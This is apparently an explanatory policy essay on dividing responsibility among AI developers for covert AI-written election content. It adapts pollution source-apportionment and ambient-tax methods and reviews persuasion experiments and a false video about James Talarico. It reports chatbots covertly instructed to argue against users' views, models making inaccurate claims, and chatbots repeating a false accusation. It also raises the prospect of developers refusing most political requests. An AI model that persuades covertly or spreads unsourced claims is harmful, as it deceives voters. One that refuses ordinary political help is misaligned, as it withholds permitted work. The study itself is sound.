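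## Can responsibility be divided among developers as pollution is divided among its sources?

A detector can estimate how much of a body of posts AI wrote. Dividing that total among developers is harder, because several models may write in similar styles and some posts will come from models that nobody tested. Air pollution scientists have worked on a similar problem, called source apportionment, since the early 1970s. They estimate how much of the mixture of exhaust, wood smoke and dust in a city's air came from each kind of source. If their methods worked for AI content, a developer could state its share without asking anyone to trust its records.

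### From chimney to monitor, and back

An emission inventory adds up what each source releases. Officials rarely measure these releases directly and usually estimate them by multiplying the amount of an activity by its emission rate. For example, if lorries drove a million kilometres a day in a city and emitted 0.1 grams of soot per kilometre, they would add 100 kilograms a day to the city's inventory. The inventory is only as accurate as the reported figures, and it omits any source that nobody has listed.

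A dispersion model starts with the inventory and uses weather and chemistry to predict how much of each source's pollution reaches a given place. A receptor model starts with the air at a monitoring station and works back to the sources. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Air Pollutant Receptor Modeling*, receptor models use the chemical and physical features of the pollution and need no emission figures or weather data. They can therefore serve as an independent check on an inventory.

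Emission inventories, dispersion models and receptor models all have rough counterparts for AI content. Combining developers' threat reports would produce an inventory, though a very incomplete one. Tracing each text from prompt to post to reader would be like dispersion modelling, and would need records from the platforms at every step. An auditor who samples public posts and infers which AI models produced them is doing something like receptor modelling.

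The EPA's chemical mass balance model relies on source profiles. A source profile is the typical mix of measurable features that marks what a source emits, such as the share of road dust that is silicon. For each chemical i:

cᵢ = Σⱼ fᵢⱼ Sⱼ

Here cᵢ is the amount of the chemical in the air, fᵢⱼ is the chemical's share of source j's emissions, and Sⱼ is the total pollution from source j. In an invented example, if a fifth of road dust is silicon and each cubic metre of air holds 5 micrograms of road dust, the dust accounts for 1 microgram of silicon. Adding the silicon from every other source should give the amount the station measured.

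Scientists know c from the air sample and f from tests on exhaust pipes, stoves and roads, so they can solve for S. They normally measure many more chemicals than there are sources, and no set of contributions fits all of them exactly. Software finds the set that fits best, giving less weight to chemicals with uncertain measurements.

*Protocol for Applying and Validating the CMB Model for PM2.5 and VOC* (Watson, Chow and Fujita, 2004) lists the conditions that the chemical mass balance (CMB) method requires. Each source's profile must stay constant and differ enough from the others, the chemicals must not react with one another, and the list of sources must be complete. There must be at least as many chemicals as sources, and the measurement errors must be random. According to the protocol, no real study fully meets these conditions. Moderate departures from them widen the margins of error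 but don't ruin the results.

Positive matrix factorization doesn't need profiles in advance. It needs many air samples instead, and estimates the profiles together with the contributions. With t standing for the sample:

cᵢₜ = Σⱼ fᵢⱼ Sⱼₜ + eᵢₜ

The last term is the part that the sources don't explain. Only the left-hand side is measured. The software searches for non-negative profiles and contributions that keep the unexplained part small across all the samples. This can work because chemicals from the same source tend to rise and fall together. The software doesn't identify the sources, so the EPA leaves it to the user to recognise one profile as wood smoke and another as diesel.

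Applied to posts, this technique might find stylistic habits that appear together on the same days, even if they come from an open-weight model that nobody had listed. But these habits might equally reflect a topic, a dialect or one campaign's template. To link them to a model, the auditor would still need samples of that model's writing.

### A winter morning near Denver

Watson and colleagues illustrate the chemical mass balance with an air sample from Welby, a site north of Denver. The sample covers six hours from 6 a.m. on 17 January 1997, when fine particles reached their highest level of the study, 53.1 micrograms per cubic metre. In the table, the figure after each ± sign is one standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error.

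| Source | Micrograms per cubic metre | Share of measured particles |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate formed in the air | 13.7 ± 1.3 | 25.8% |
| Heavy diesel vehicles | 7.2 ± 1.8 | 13.6% |
| Ammonium sulphate formed in the air | 6.8 ± 0.8 | 12.9% |
| Petrol vehicles that emit visible smoke | 6.5 ± 3.7 | 12.3% |
| Road dust | 6.4 ± 1.7 | 12.0% |
| Other petrol vehicles, starting cold | 3.3 ± 2.1 | 6.3% |
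| Wood stoves burning hardwood | 2.5 ± 1.3 | 4.6% |
| Cooking meat | 1.9 ± 2.0 | 3.5% |
| Other petrol vehicles, warmed up | 0.9 ± 0.4 | 1.7% |
| Fireplaces burning softwood | 0.8 ± 0.5 | 1.5% |
| Coal-fired power stations | −0.3 ± 1.2 | −0.5% |

Together the estimates account for 94% of the particles. Some are quite precise; the diesel estimate, for example, is nearly four times its standard error. But the estimate for cooking meat is smaller than its standard error, so the true amount could easily be zero.

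An AI developer would like to get a result like the one for the power stations. Their estimated contribution is below zero, which is physically impossible but means that the method found no sign of them. Yet Watson and colleagues suggest taking two or three standard errors as an upper limit on a source's contribution. For the power stations that is 2.5 to 3.7 micrograms, so even this favourable result leaves room for a contribution of about 5% to 7% of all the particles.

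The coal row also covers only what leaves the chimney as particles. Power stations emit sulphur dioxide too, a gas that turns into sulphate in the air, and the method lists sulphate separately without attributing it to the sources of the gas. A power company that quoted only the coal row could therefore be leaving out its share of the sulphate, which makes up another 12.9%. A developer's contribution would be understated in the same way if an auditor excluded all AI text that someone had later rewritten.

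The results depend heavily on which profiles the scientists choose. When they used profiles from different tests of hardwood stoves, the stoves' estimated share of the carbon in the particles ranged from 5.7% to 21.7%. When they used the profile of a synthetic fireplace log, the log appeared to supply 47% of the carbon and the estimate for diesel fell below zero. Soot from the log and from diesel engines is rich in elemental carbon, so the software had attributed diesel soot to fireplaces.

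Researchers have also tested the method on simulated cities, where they knew each source's true contribution. With four sources, the estimates were off by about 30%, even when the profiles were quite unreliable. With ten sources, some of which resembled one another, the average error rose to about 50% for coal and 130% for background pollution from elsewhere.

These difficulties limit how finely anyone can divide the total. The Forest Encyclopedia puts the usual maximum at five or six types of source, and the EPA notes that the method can't separate individual emitters within a type. That is often enough for air policy, because a city can restrict wood stoves without knowing whose stove pollutes most. But responsibility for AI content falls on particular companies, and the method would treat two companies whose models write alike as a single source.

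### Checking the reports against the air

Receptor models have proved most useful for checking inventories. Watson and colleagues write that most inventories attribute 80% to 90% of suspended particles to dust, whereas studies of the air have found substantial contributions from other sources. An early version of the method, used in Portland, Oregon, was the first to identify home wood burning as a major source of particles in an American city. EPA's *Chemical Mass Balance (CMB) Model* recommends the method for confirming or adjusting inventories.

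There is a larger discrepancy in estimates of methane from American oil and gas. In 2024 the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, reported aircraft measurements from regions with 70% of the onshore production in the contiguous United States. Emissions were over four times the EPA's estimates for the same areas, which were based on data reported by the industry. The group's satellite, MethaneSAT, launched in March of that year, later measured oil and gas emissions at 50% above the EPA's national inventory and a widely used global database. In the Permian Basin, the largest American oil field, emissions were nearly four times the official estimates, according to Gizmodo, and a senator opened an investigation into the difference.

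Both sets of measurements found more methane than the official inventories report, though the size of the gap depends on the region and on which official figure is used. The group that built the instruments also campaigns for tighter rules. But the gap needn't be the result of dishonesty. The Environmental Defense Fund says official tracking extrapolates from very few measurements, and MethaneSAT's operators say small, scattered leaks add up to a large share of the total.

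Threat reports have the same weakness, since developers list the operations they found and can only guess at the small ones they missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers report a total of 2,000 covert posts on a network during an election, and an auditor's sample suggests that AI wrote about 6,000. The other 4,000 might come from undetected accounts, open-weight models or errors in the auditor's detector. The comparison can't show whose models wrote them, just as a satellite reading for a whole oil field doesn't show which company is leaking. It would still show that the combined reports can't support a claim that AI's part was small.

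### Two models with different habits

An example with invented figures shows how an auditor might apply the chemical mass balance to posts. The auditor has measured how often each of two stylistic features, perhaps a turn of phrase and a way of punctuating lists, appears in posts by people, by model X and by model Y.

| | Posts by people | Posts by model X | Posts by model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 10% | 50% | 30% |
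| Feature 2 | 5% | 10% | 40% |

In a large sample from a social network, feature 1 appears in 20% of posts and feature 2 in 9.5%. If h, x and y are the shares that people, model X and model Y wrote, then:

0.10h + 0.50x + 0.30y = 0.20

0.05h + 0.10x + 0.40y = 0.095

h + x + y = 1

The only solution is that 70% of the posts came from people, 20% from model X and 10% from model Y. The auditor has divided the posts among their sources without deciding who wrote any particular post. A small mistake would change these estimates only slightly. If the auditor misread the second rate as 9.6%, they would be 19.8% for X and 10.3% for Y.

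Now suppose Y's developer had trained it on X's output, so that feature 1 appears in 48% of Y's posts and feature 2 in 11%. With the same true shares, the features would appear in 21.8% and 6.6% of all posts, and an auditor with perfect measurements would still recover shares of 20% for X and 10% for Y. But if the auditor misread the second rate as 6.7%, the estimate for X would fall to about 12% and the estimate for Y would rise to 18%. In a sample of 10,000 posts, chance alone would typically move that rate by about 0.25 percentage points, more than twice the misreading.

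The total for the two models hardly changes, at just over 30%. Watson and colleagues describe the same pattern in air pollution studies, where estimates for two similar sources can be far off, even negative, while their sum stays very close to the truth. An auditor could therefore be confident about AI's share of the posts and have almost no idea how to divide it between X and Y. This problem is realistic, because style classifiers already attribute most text by some Chinese models to Claude.

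The auditor could report the two models together, as air scientists do when they combine petrol and diesel exhaust into one figure for motor vehicles. X's developer could then cite 30% as an upper limit on its share, since X can't have written more than the two models did together. The developer would have to either accept responsibility for its rival's posts as well as its own or help the auditor find features that separate them.

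### How posts differ from particles

Oak burns much as it did thirty years ago, but a language model's style can change with every update. People's style changes too, and operators have reasons to disguise theirs. The next table uses the original profiles again and keeps the true shares at 20% for X and 10% for Y. In each row, one habit has changed and the auditor doesn't know it.

| Change since the auditor measured the profiles | Estimate for X | Estimate for Y |
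|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% |
| People use feature 1 in 12% of posts instead of 10% | 23.8% | 9.5% |
| An update to X cuts its use of feature 1 from 50% to 40% | 14.6% | 10.8% |
| Operators delete feature 2 from half of the Y posts that contain it | 23.1% | 3.8% |

The change in people's habits is the smallest in the table, but it adds nearly four percentage points to the estimate of X's share because people wrote most of the posts. Even if X had written nothing, this kind of error could make it appear to have written several per cent of the network's posts. A developer whose share is small therefore has a strong reason to want a recent, careful sample of human writing from the same network and on the same subjects.

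X's developer could also lower its estimate by changing the model's style after the auditor had measured it. To prevent this, the auditor would have to measure the profiles again during the election. The auditor would also have to use the kinds of requests that operators make, because a chatbot asked to write like an angry pensioner has a different profile from the same chatbot asked for a press release. Measuring the profiles of open-weight models may be impossible, because anyone can retrain a copy and change its profile.

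With only two features and three unknown shares, the auditor cannot notice any of these changes, because the equations have an exact solution in every row. The Denver scientists used 85 chemicals for at most 11 sources, and left some chemicals out of the calculation as a check. The listed sources explained only about a fifth of the zinc in the air, which was one of the chemicals left out. That suggested a missing source, and excess zinc often comes from nearby metalworking. An auditor of posts should likewise measure dozens of features and leave some out of the calculation as a check.

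Text also changes on its way to the reader, as smoke does in the air. Air scientists can sometimes allow for these changes with "aged" profiles, which describe a source's smoke after hours of sunlight and chemical reactions. An auditor could make aged profiles for AI text by having people edit, translate and shorten a model's output as operators do. But operators, unlike the atmosphere, can adapt to the auditor's methods. Once they learn which features the auditor counts, they can remove them. In the last row of the table, such edits hide most of Y's share and make X look worse. Operators could also add features typical of X to Y's text to incriminate X's developer.

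#### Shares of text and shares of harm

Even if every post were attributed to the right developer, each developer's share of the posts could differ from its share of the harm, because a count gives the most-viewed and least-viewed of the Rybar posts equal weight. The auditor can partly correct this by sampling views instead of posts, so that a widely read post is more likely to be selected, but views don't measure persuasion. Pollution poses a similar problem, since the land that loses the most soil doesn't necessarily do the most damage to a river.

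A model's share of the posts also differs from its marginal contribution. Ammonium nitrate, the largest item in the Denver sample, forms from two gases, ammonia and nitric acid. If ammonia is scarce, reducing nitric acid may make little difference, so scientists use a separate chemical model to predict the effect of a cut. A covert campaign similarly needs both text and accounts with an audience. If its operators have more text than they can use, losing one model might change nothing, even though that model wrote a fifth of their posts.

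But shares have the advantage of adding up to the total harm, so ten interchangeable models can't all have a share of zero, even if each has a marginal contribution of zero. Apportionment would also be based on what each model wrote, whereas market-share liability is based on sales. A developer should therefore report both its share, to show its part in what happened, and its marginal contribution, to show what its withdrawal would change.

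Air pollution is also harmful wherever people breathe it, whereas much AI-written political text is harmless or useful. A candidate may use a chatbot to explain a housing policy or translate a leaflet on how to register to vote. Dividing responsibility for manipulation would therefore have to involve counting only covert content.

### People who never use AI

Epidemiologists have started to adapt another idea from pollution research, the distinction between ambient and personal exposure (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026, *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*). For air, ambient exposure is the pollution in the shared environment, and personal exposure is what an individual takes in. For AI, personal exposure means choosing to use it, as when someone asks a chatbot for medical advice. Ambient exposure comes from AI in the surroundings, such as the algorithms that select what people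 see in their news feeds, and reaches people whether or not they use AI themselves.

When a voter asks ChatGPT to compare two candidates, the exposure is personal, and OpenAI can log the conversation. If the voter instead reads a chatbot-written comment on X, the exposure is much closer to ambient, and the chatbot's developer has no record of the reader. Parikh and colleagues cite a survey in which 57% of American adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. The other 43% can also read AI-written posts, so a developer that studied only its own users would miss them.

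The distinction also creates a problem for measuring effects by comparing users with non-users. For example, if AI-written posts shifted everyone's support for a candidate by one point, and using a chatbot shifted users' support by another half point, the comparison would find only the half point, because the posts had affected non-users too. Parikh and colleagues call this interference, since one person's use of AI changes what other people encounter.

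Air scientists can often measure background pollution just outside a city and subtract it from the city's level. AI exposure has no such boundary, because a single model update can reach millions of people in different countries on the same day. As a partial substitute, Parikh and colleagues suggest studying sudden policy changes, such as a change to a platform's safety filters.

The paper also describes limits to the comparison. AI can help as well as harm, and the effect may not grow steadily with the dose, since moderate use could be beneficial and heavy use harmful. The models also change between measurements. The paper is about health and proposes a research programme, so it does not estimate anyone's exposure to political content. Its distinction between personal and ambient exposure is still useful for judging a developer's evidence, because usage records describe personal exposure,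 while most of the concern about covert campaigns is about ambient exposure.

### Charging everyone for the total

If nobody can work out each developer's share, a regulator might do without the shares. Water regulators have considered this for farms, because rain washes fertiliser and manure from many fields into the same river and measuring each farm's share is usually impractical. Lawyers call this runoff nonpoint source pollution because it doesn't come from a pipe or another definite outlet.

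Courts can deal with such pollution, but slowly. *Reviving Federal Common Law to Remedy Nonpoint Source Pollution* (Sakati, 2025) describes a lawsuit that Oklahoma brought in 2005 against poultry companies in Arkansas, whose waste was polluting a river the two states share. A federal court held the companies liable in 2023, after several national elections had passed. Oklahoma had the advantage of a polluted river it could test and a known group of companies upstream.

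Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed a tax that avoids the question of shares. The regulator measures the pollution in the river, P, and compares it with a target, M. Every suspected polluter then owes:

T = t(P − M) + k if P is above M

T = t(P − M) if P is at or below M

Here t is a rate per unit of pollution and k is a fixed penalty for missing the target. Both can differ between polluters. Economists such as Karp call this kind of charge an ambient tax.

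Unusually, the scheme charges each polluter for the whole excess. In an invented example, ten farms share a river, each unit of pollution does $1,000 of damage, the target is 100 units and the regulator measures 110. If the charge per excess unit, t, is $1,000 and there is no fixed penalty, each farm owes $10,000, so together they pay $100,000 for $10,000 of excess damage. The overcharge is deliberate, because it lets a farm that cuts its pollution by one unit save $1,000, exactly the damage it has prevented. If the farms split a single $10,000 bill, the same cut would save the farm only $100, and each farmer would be tempted to leave the cuts to the others.

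Below the target, the formula becomes a subsidy, so at 90 units the government would owe each of the ten farms $10,000. A regulator can avoid this by using only the fixed penalty or combining it with a low rate. In every version, the farms choose their own methods and nobody has to inspect their fields. But Segerson acknowledges that setting the rates requires a lot of information, including what it costs each polluter to cut back and how much its efforts change the total.

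*Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008) found that such taxes kept pollution close to the socially best level in laboratory games when players couldn't communicate. When players could talk to one another, they cut pollution considerably further than was worthwhile, but the paper showed that a regulator could correct for this by rescaling the tax.

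#### The Everglades

Governments have rarely tried ambient taxes, but Florida came close with a 1994 law to protect the Everglades wetlands from phosphorus. Bao (2022), in *Command-Control Versus Market Incentive Policies for Non-point Source Pollution*, explains how it worked. Farms in the region paid a tax that started at $24.89 an acre and rose over time. The region as a whole had to cut its phosphorus by 25% from a baseline that officials adjusted for each year's weather. For every percentage point cut beyond 25%, all the farms earned credits against future tax increases. *The polluter pays principle and Everglades restoration* calls the tax a unique example of making polluters pay for nonpoint pollution.

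The region beat its target in every year but one between 1994 and 2013. This success can't be attributed to the group credits alone, because the law also required every farm to adopt approved practices, and farms could earn further credits for their own reductions. The farms also drain through pumps into canals, so the authorities could measure each farm's runoff and use the data if the region failed three years in a row. Bao estimates that the financial incentives could have achieved the same reduction as the mandatory practices at 20% lower cost, but this estimate doesn't separate the group credits from the individual ones.

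#### An ambient tax on developers

For AI, the regulator would measure the amount of covert AI-written content during an election and charge every large developer according to the total. One advantage is that the regulator would not need access to private conversations or a way to tell which developer's model wrote a post. Developers would also have a reason to share leads promptly, because each would benefit when a competitor caught an operation.

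However, the developers who paid might have little control over the total. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, note that a tax needs a measurable base and a suitable taxpayer, and that companies may move their activity to places that don't charge it. Operators can switch even more easily, by downloading an open-weight model from abroad. If such models wrote most of the covert content, companies with careful safeguards would pay for posts they couldn't have prevented, and improving those safeguards would barely lower their tax.

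Covert operators could also raise the charge on purpose. A farmer gains nothing by polluting a river to raise a neighbour's tax, but a hostile government might want to cost American AI companies millions of dollars by publishing large numbers of cheap posts. The total amount of covert AI content would also rise during a bitterly contested election, whatever the developers did. Florida could adjust its baseline for rainfall because it had years of measurements, but nobody has a comparable record of covert AI content.

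Developers talk to one another all the time, so they might cut back too far, as the players did in the laboratory. The easiest way to cut back would be to refuse most political requests. A regulator could lower the rate to compensate, but only if it knew how much lawful speech each refusal prevented.

For these reasons, an ambient tax large enough to change developers' behaviour would probably be unfair and possibly harmful. A regulator might still threaten to impose one. *Nonpoint Pollution Control* examines how such a threat can induce polluters to cut pollution voluntarily. But the threat would be weak if developers doubted that the regulator could measure the total harm.

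A modest flat charge looks more practical. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes on the AI sector could pay for oversight. Here, the money could fund regular sampling of posts and up-to-date profiles of the main models. The regulator could then give credits to individual developers, as one part of Florida's scheme did for farms that proved their own reductions. A developer would pay the full charge unless it produced good evidence that its share was small. That would give it a financial reason to keep records, submit its models for profiling and help auditors distinguish its text from its competitors'. Developers of open-weight models have no usage records to offer, so they could earn credits only through evidence from the public samples.

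## How much does AI-made content change elections?

A developer's share of covert posts doesn't measure how many votes the posts changed. To estimate that, researchers have to compare people who encountered the content with similar people who did not, for example by choosing at random who talks to a persuasive chatbot. In these experiments, the estimated effect on people's choices ranges from about 1 percentage point to more than 20, depending largely on whether the researchers arranged a conversation about the subject or waited for one to happen.

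### Persuasion in paid experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for a set position, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved ratings by about 9 points. The researchers estimated that a model with every persuasive advantage they had tried would move ratings by 16 points, or by more than 26 among people who initially disagreed.

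Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring the argument to the individual always added less than 1 point. In the most persuasive settings, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But the errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model that researchers told to invent evidence was no more persuasive than one without that instruction.

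The results for small models matter most for estimating a developer's marginal contribution. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose replies for an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator with the skill to do this kind of training may therefore lose little persuasive power if it loses access to a leading chatbot.

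Most known influence operations publish posts and articles rather than hold long conversations. In the same experiments, some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The conversation was 2.9 points (41%) more persuasive than the message, which implies that the message moved its readers by about 7 points.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests during real election campaigns. Before the 2024 American presidential election, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The researchers repeated the test before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where the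 average shift was about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

People can lower their rating of a candidate from 80 to 77 and still vote for them. Lin and colleagues also asked the American participants whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. The pro-Harris conversations raised the share choosing Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump conversations raised Trump's share by 1.4. In Canada, the share choosing the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, rose by 7.2 points after a conversation in his favour, but by only 2.5 when the model had instructions to avoid facts.

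It is unclear whether the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia's press release, *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025), says they did, but the paper's supplement says the researchers told the American participants that the AI was neutral. If the supplement is right, the American results may overstate what an openly partisan chatbot could do.

### Compared with human persuaders, and months later

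Influence operations employed people to write posts before chatbots existed, so a developer's marginal contribution depends on how much better its model is than those writers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more.

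The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since received extra coaching. Posts on a social network are usually short too, so a model may help an operation produce many more posts without making each one more persuasive than a skilled person's.

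When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated the political statements again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Earlier studies with shorter gaps found slower decay. In the 2025 experiments with 19 models, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of the effect they measured lasted more than a month, or a quarter if everyone who skipped the follow-up had gone back to their old view.

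An operation might also want to change what people do, as well as their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. Signing required a name and an email address. Conversations with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the petition.

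If voting works the same way, an operation could change a result by getting its own side to vote, without changing anyone's mind. Lin and colleagues found some sign of this. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump model rated themselves 2.6 points more likely to vote, and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris model 2.4 points. But signing a petition or saying you will vote takes less effort than voting, so neither study shows how many people AI could get to vote.

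### The same persuasion in ordinary use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to read an argument they would probably never have looked for. The results therefore describe the effect on people who read the argument carefully. In ordinary life, most people never see the post, scroll past it, or read it and then see the opposite claim an hour later. Suppose a message moves careful readers by 7 points, but only 1 in 50 of the people who come across it reads it carefully and the rest are unaffected. The average effect on everyone who comes across it is then 7 / 50, or 0.14 points.

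*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence on the size of this gap. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided the users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

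That one open conversation moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, a unit based on how much views normally differ. The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034, about a tenth as much and barely distinguishable from zero. Velez and colleagues then treated one survey question as a referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month. On that measure, the open conversation moved 21% of votes in the intended direction and the hidden persuasion moved 1%.

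One reason is that the chatbot had few chances to persuade users. It brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had chosen the subject because it is relevant to many everyday questions about work and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it. Even after the researchers added suggested topics and an economic news story to the site, four in ten users never encountered it.

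Rarity explains only part of the gap. Among people who received an argument because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words in each conversation that included one, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

A company could instruct its chatbot to persuade more forcefully, but users might notice. Even with these restrained instructions, users were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A reputation for bias also makes a chatbot less persuasive, as DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

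The experiment could overstate or understate how much hidden persuasion would change an election. Many Americans have no firm opinion on basic income, and the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, so persuasion was probably easier than it would be in a heated election. But the researchers didn't use a model specially trained to persuade. They also tested a company manipulating its own users, which is a different threat from an outside operation that uses a chatbot to write posts for other people. An outside operation also has to find an audience, and many of those that developers have exposed barely had one.

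Few people seem to talk to chatbots about elections. Velez and colleagues found that only about 0.7% of conversations on their platform concerned the November 2026 midterm elections. They also cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude touched on elections or voting and about 0.01% included requests for advice on how to vote. Chatbots are so popular that even a tiny share can involve many people. At 0.01%, 100 million conversations would include 10,000 requests for voting advice.

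### Exposure studies and reviews of past elections

Political campaigns had trouble changing votes long before AI. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than 1 percentage point. Kalla and Broockman (2018) reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact with American voters, such as visits and phone calls, and found that it had minimal persuasive effects in general elections.

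Studies of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake American accounts on Twitter around the 2016 election, also found little effect. Eady and colleagues (2023) repeatedly surveyed about 1,500 Americans and matched their answers to the accounts they followed. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes or votes. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures, and exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, who were unlikely to need persuading. Bail and colleagues (2020) followed 1,239 Twitter users for a month in late 2017 and found no substantial effect from interacting with the agency's accounts.

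These studies examined real exposure, so they are more relevant to covert posts than any paid conversation is. However, the exposure wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences between the people who saw the accounts and those who didn't could have hidden an effect or created the appearance of one. The agency's staff also wrote their posts by hand. AI may have changed how much such an operation can publish and how fluent its posts sound, but the operation would still have to reach people who might change their minds.

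Reviews of the 2024 elections found little visible damage from AI content, although many people had expected a larger effect in what was supposed to be the "first AI election", as The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls. Meta reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably altered the American result, although they thought it had inflamed political debate. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined 78 political uses of AI and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. The deceptive ones would mostly have been cheap to imitate without AI, which suggests that AI's marginal contribution was small even where the content did harm.

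Those reviews are out of date because they cover the models of 2024, and they mostly counted content that somebody had noticed. They also could hardly have found anything other than "no measurable effect", since none of them could compare the election with one in which AI was unavailable.

The Canadian and Polish experiments show that a chatbot could sway voters during the 2025 campaigns, but not that any chatbot did. The basic income experiment is similarly limited as evidence on the 2026 midterms. Velez and colleagues published it three weeks after the vote, but their last survey closed on 1 October, and the experiment measured opinions on a policy, not a candidate.

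### The false video of James Talarico

The midterms produced one well-documented case of a false video reaching a large audience. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated. The man in it claimed to be a former student of Talarico's, but the real person whose name was used said it was not him, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026).

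The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published the day before the election, reports that more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers. In 2024, the group had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

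The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked widely used AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, and so did AI Overview, the summary that Google shows above its search results. AI Overview cited sources that didn't mention the matter. In September, Google and Microsoft had announced safeguards for the midterms.

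The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the failure to a data void, a period when a new claim is online but no reliable source has addressed it. A chatbot that searches the web during that period may find only the claim. Storm-1516 may not have been targeting chatbots, but its story had more authority as an answer from Google or Microsoft than it would have had as a post by an unknown account on X.

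AI therefore contributed to this case in two separate ways, one harder to measure than the other. Knowing that Storm-1516 probably made the video doesn't reveal which company's model generated it, and that company may not know how many people watched. Developers can rarely count the people exposed to a false claim, but here Google and Microsoft could search their own records for everyone who asked about Talarico that week, count how many received the claim, and see how quickly the answers improved.

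The 850,000 figure doesn't measure the effect on the Senate race. It probably includes repeat views and views by many people who couldn't vote in Texas. Some of the Texans who saw the claim had already voted, but others may have voted the same day, before they could forget it or see a correction.

Talarico also faced attacks other than the video. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that a conservative nonprofit released AI-generated advertisements against him in June. A week before the video, a different false claim, about a hospital, spread on X with the help of 605 copied or nearly identical posts. International Business Times UK's *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (2026) notes that the analysis behind this figure found no independent proof of coordination. Even if a poll had shown a fall in Talarico's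 support in late October, the pollster could not have said which of these attacks, if any, had caused it.

### From people reached to votes moved

An invented example shows how small such an effect could be and still matter. An operation uses AI to write posts that reach 200,000 voters. Two in every 100 of them change their minds and decide to vote for the operation's candidate. A quarter of these still hold that view on election day, when 5 million people vote:

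200,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 1,000 votes

1,000 / 5,000,000 = 0.02% of votes cast

No opinion poll could detect a shift of 0.02 percentage points. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, roughly 150 times as large. To reduce the margin to 0.02 points, a pollster would need a random sample of about 24 million people, several times the number who voted. The official result counts every vote, but it doesn't show which 1,000 votes changed because of AI-made content and which changed for other reasons.

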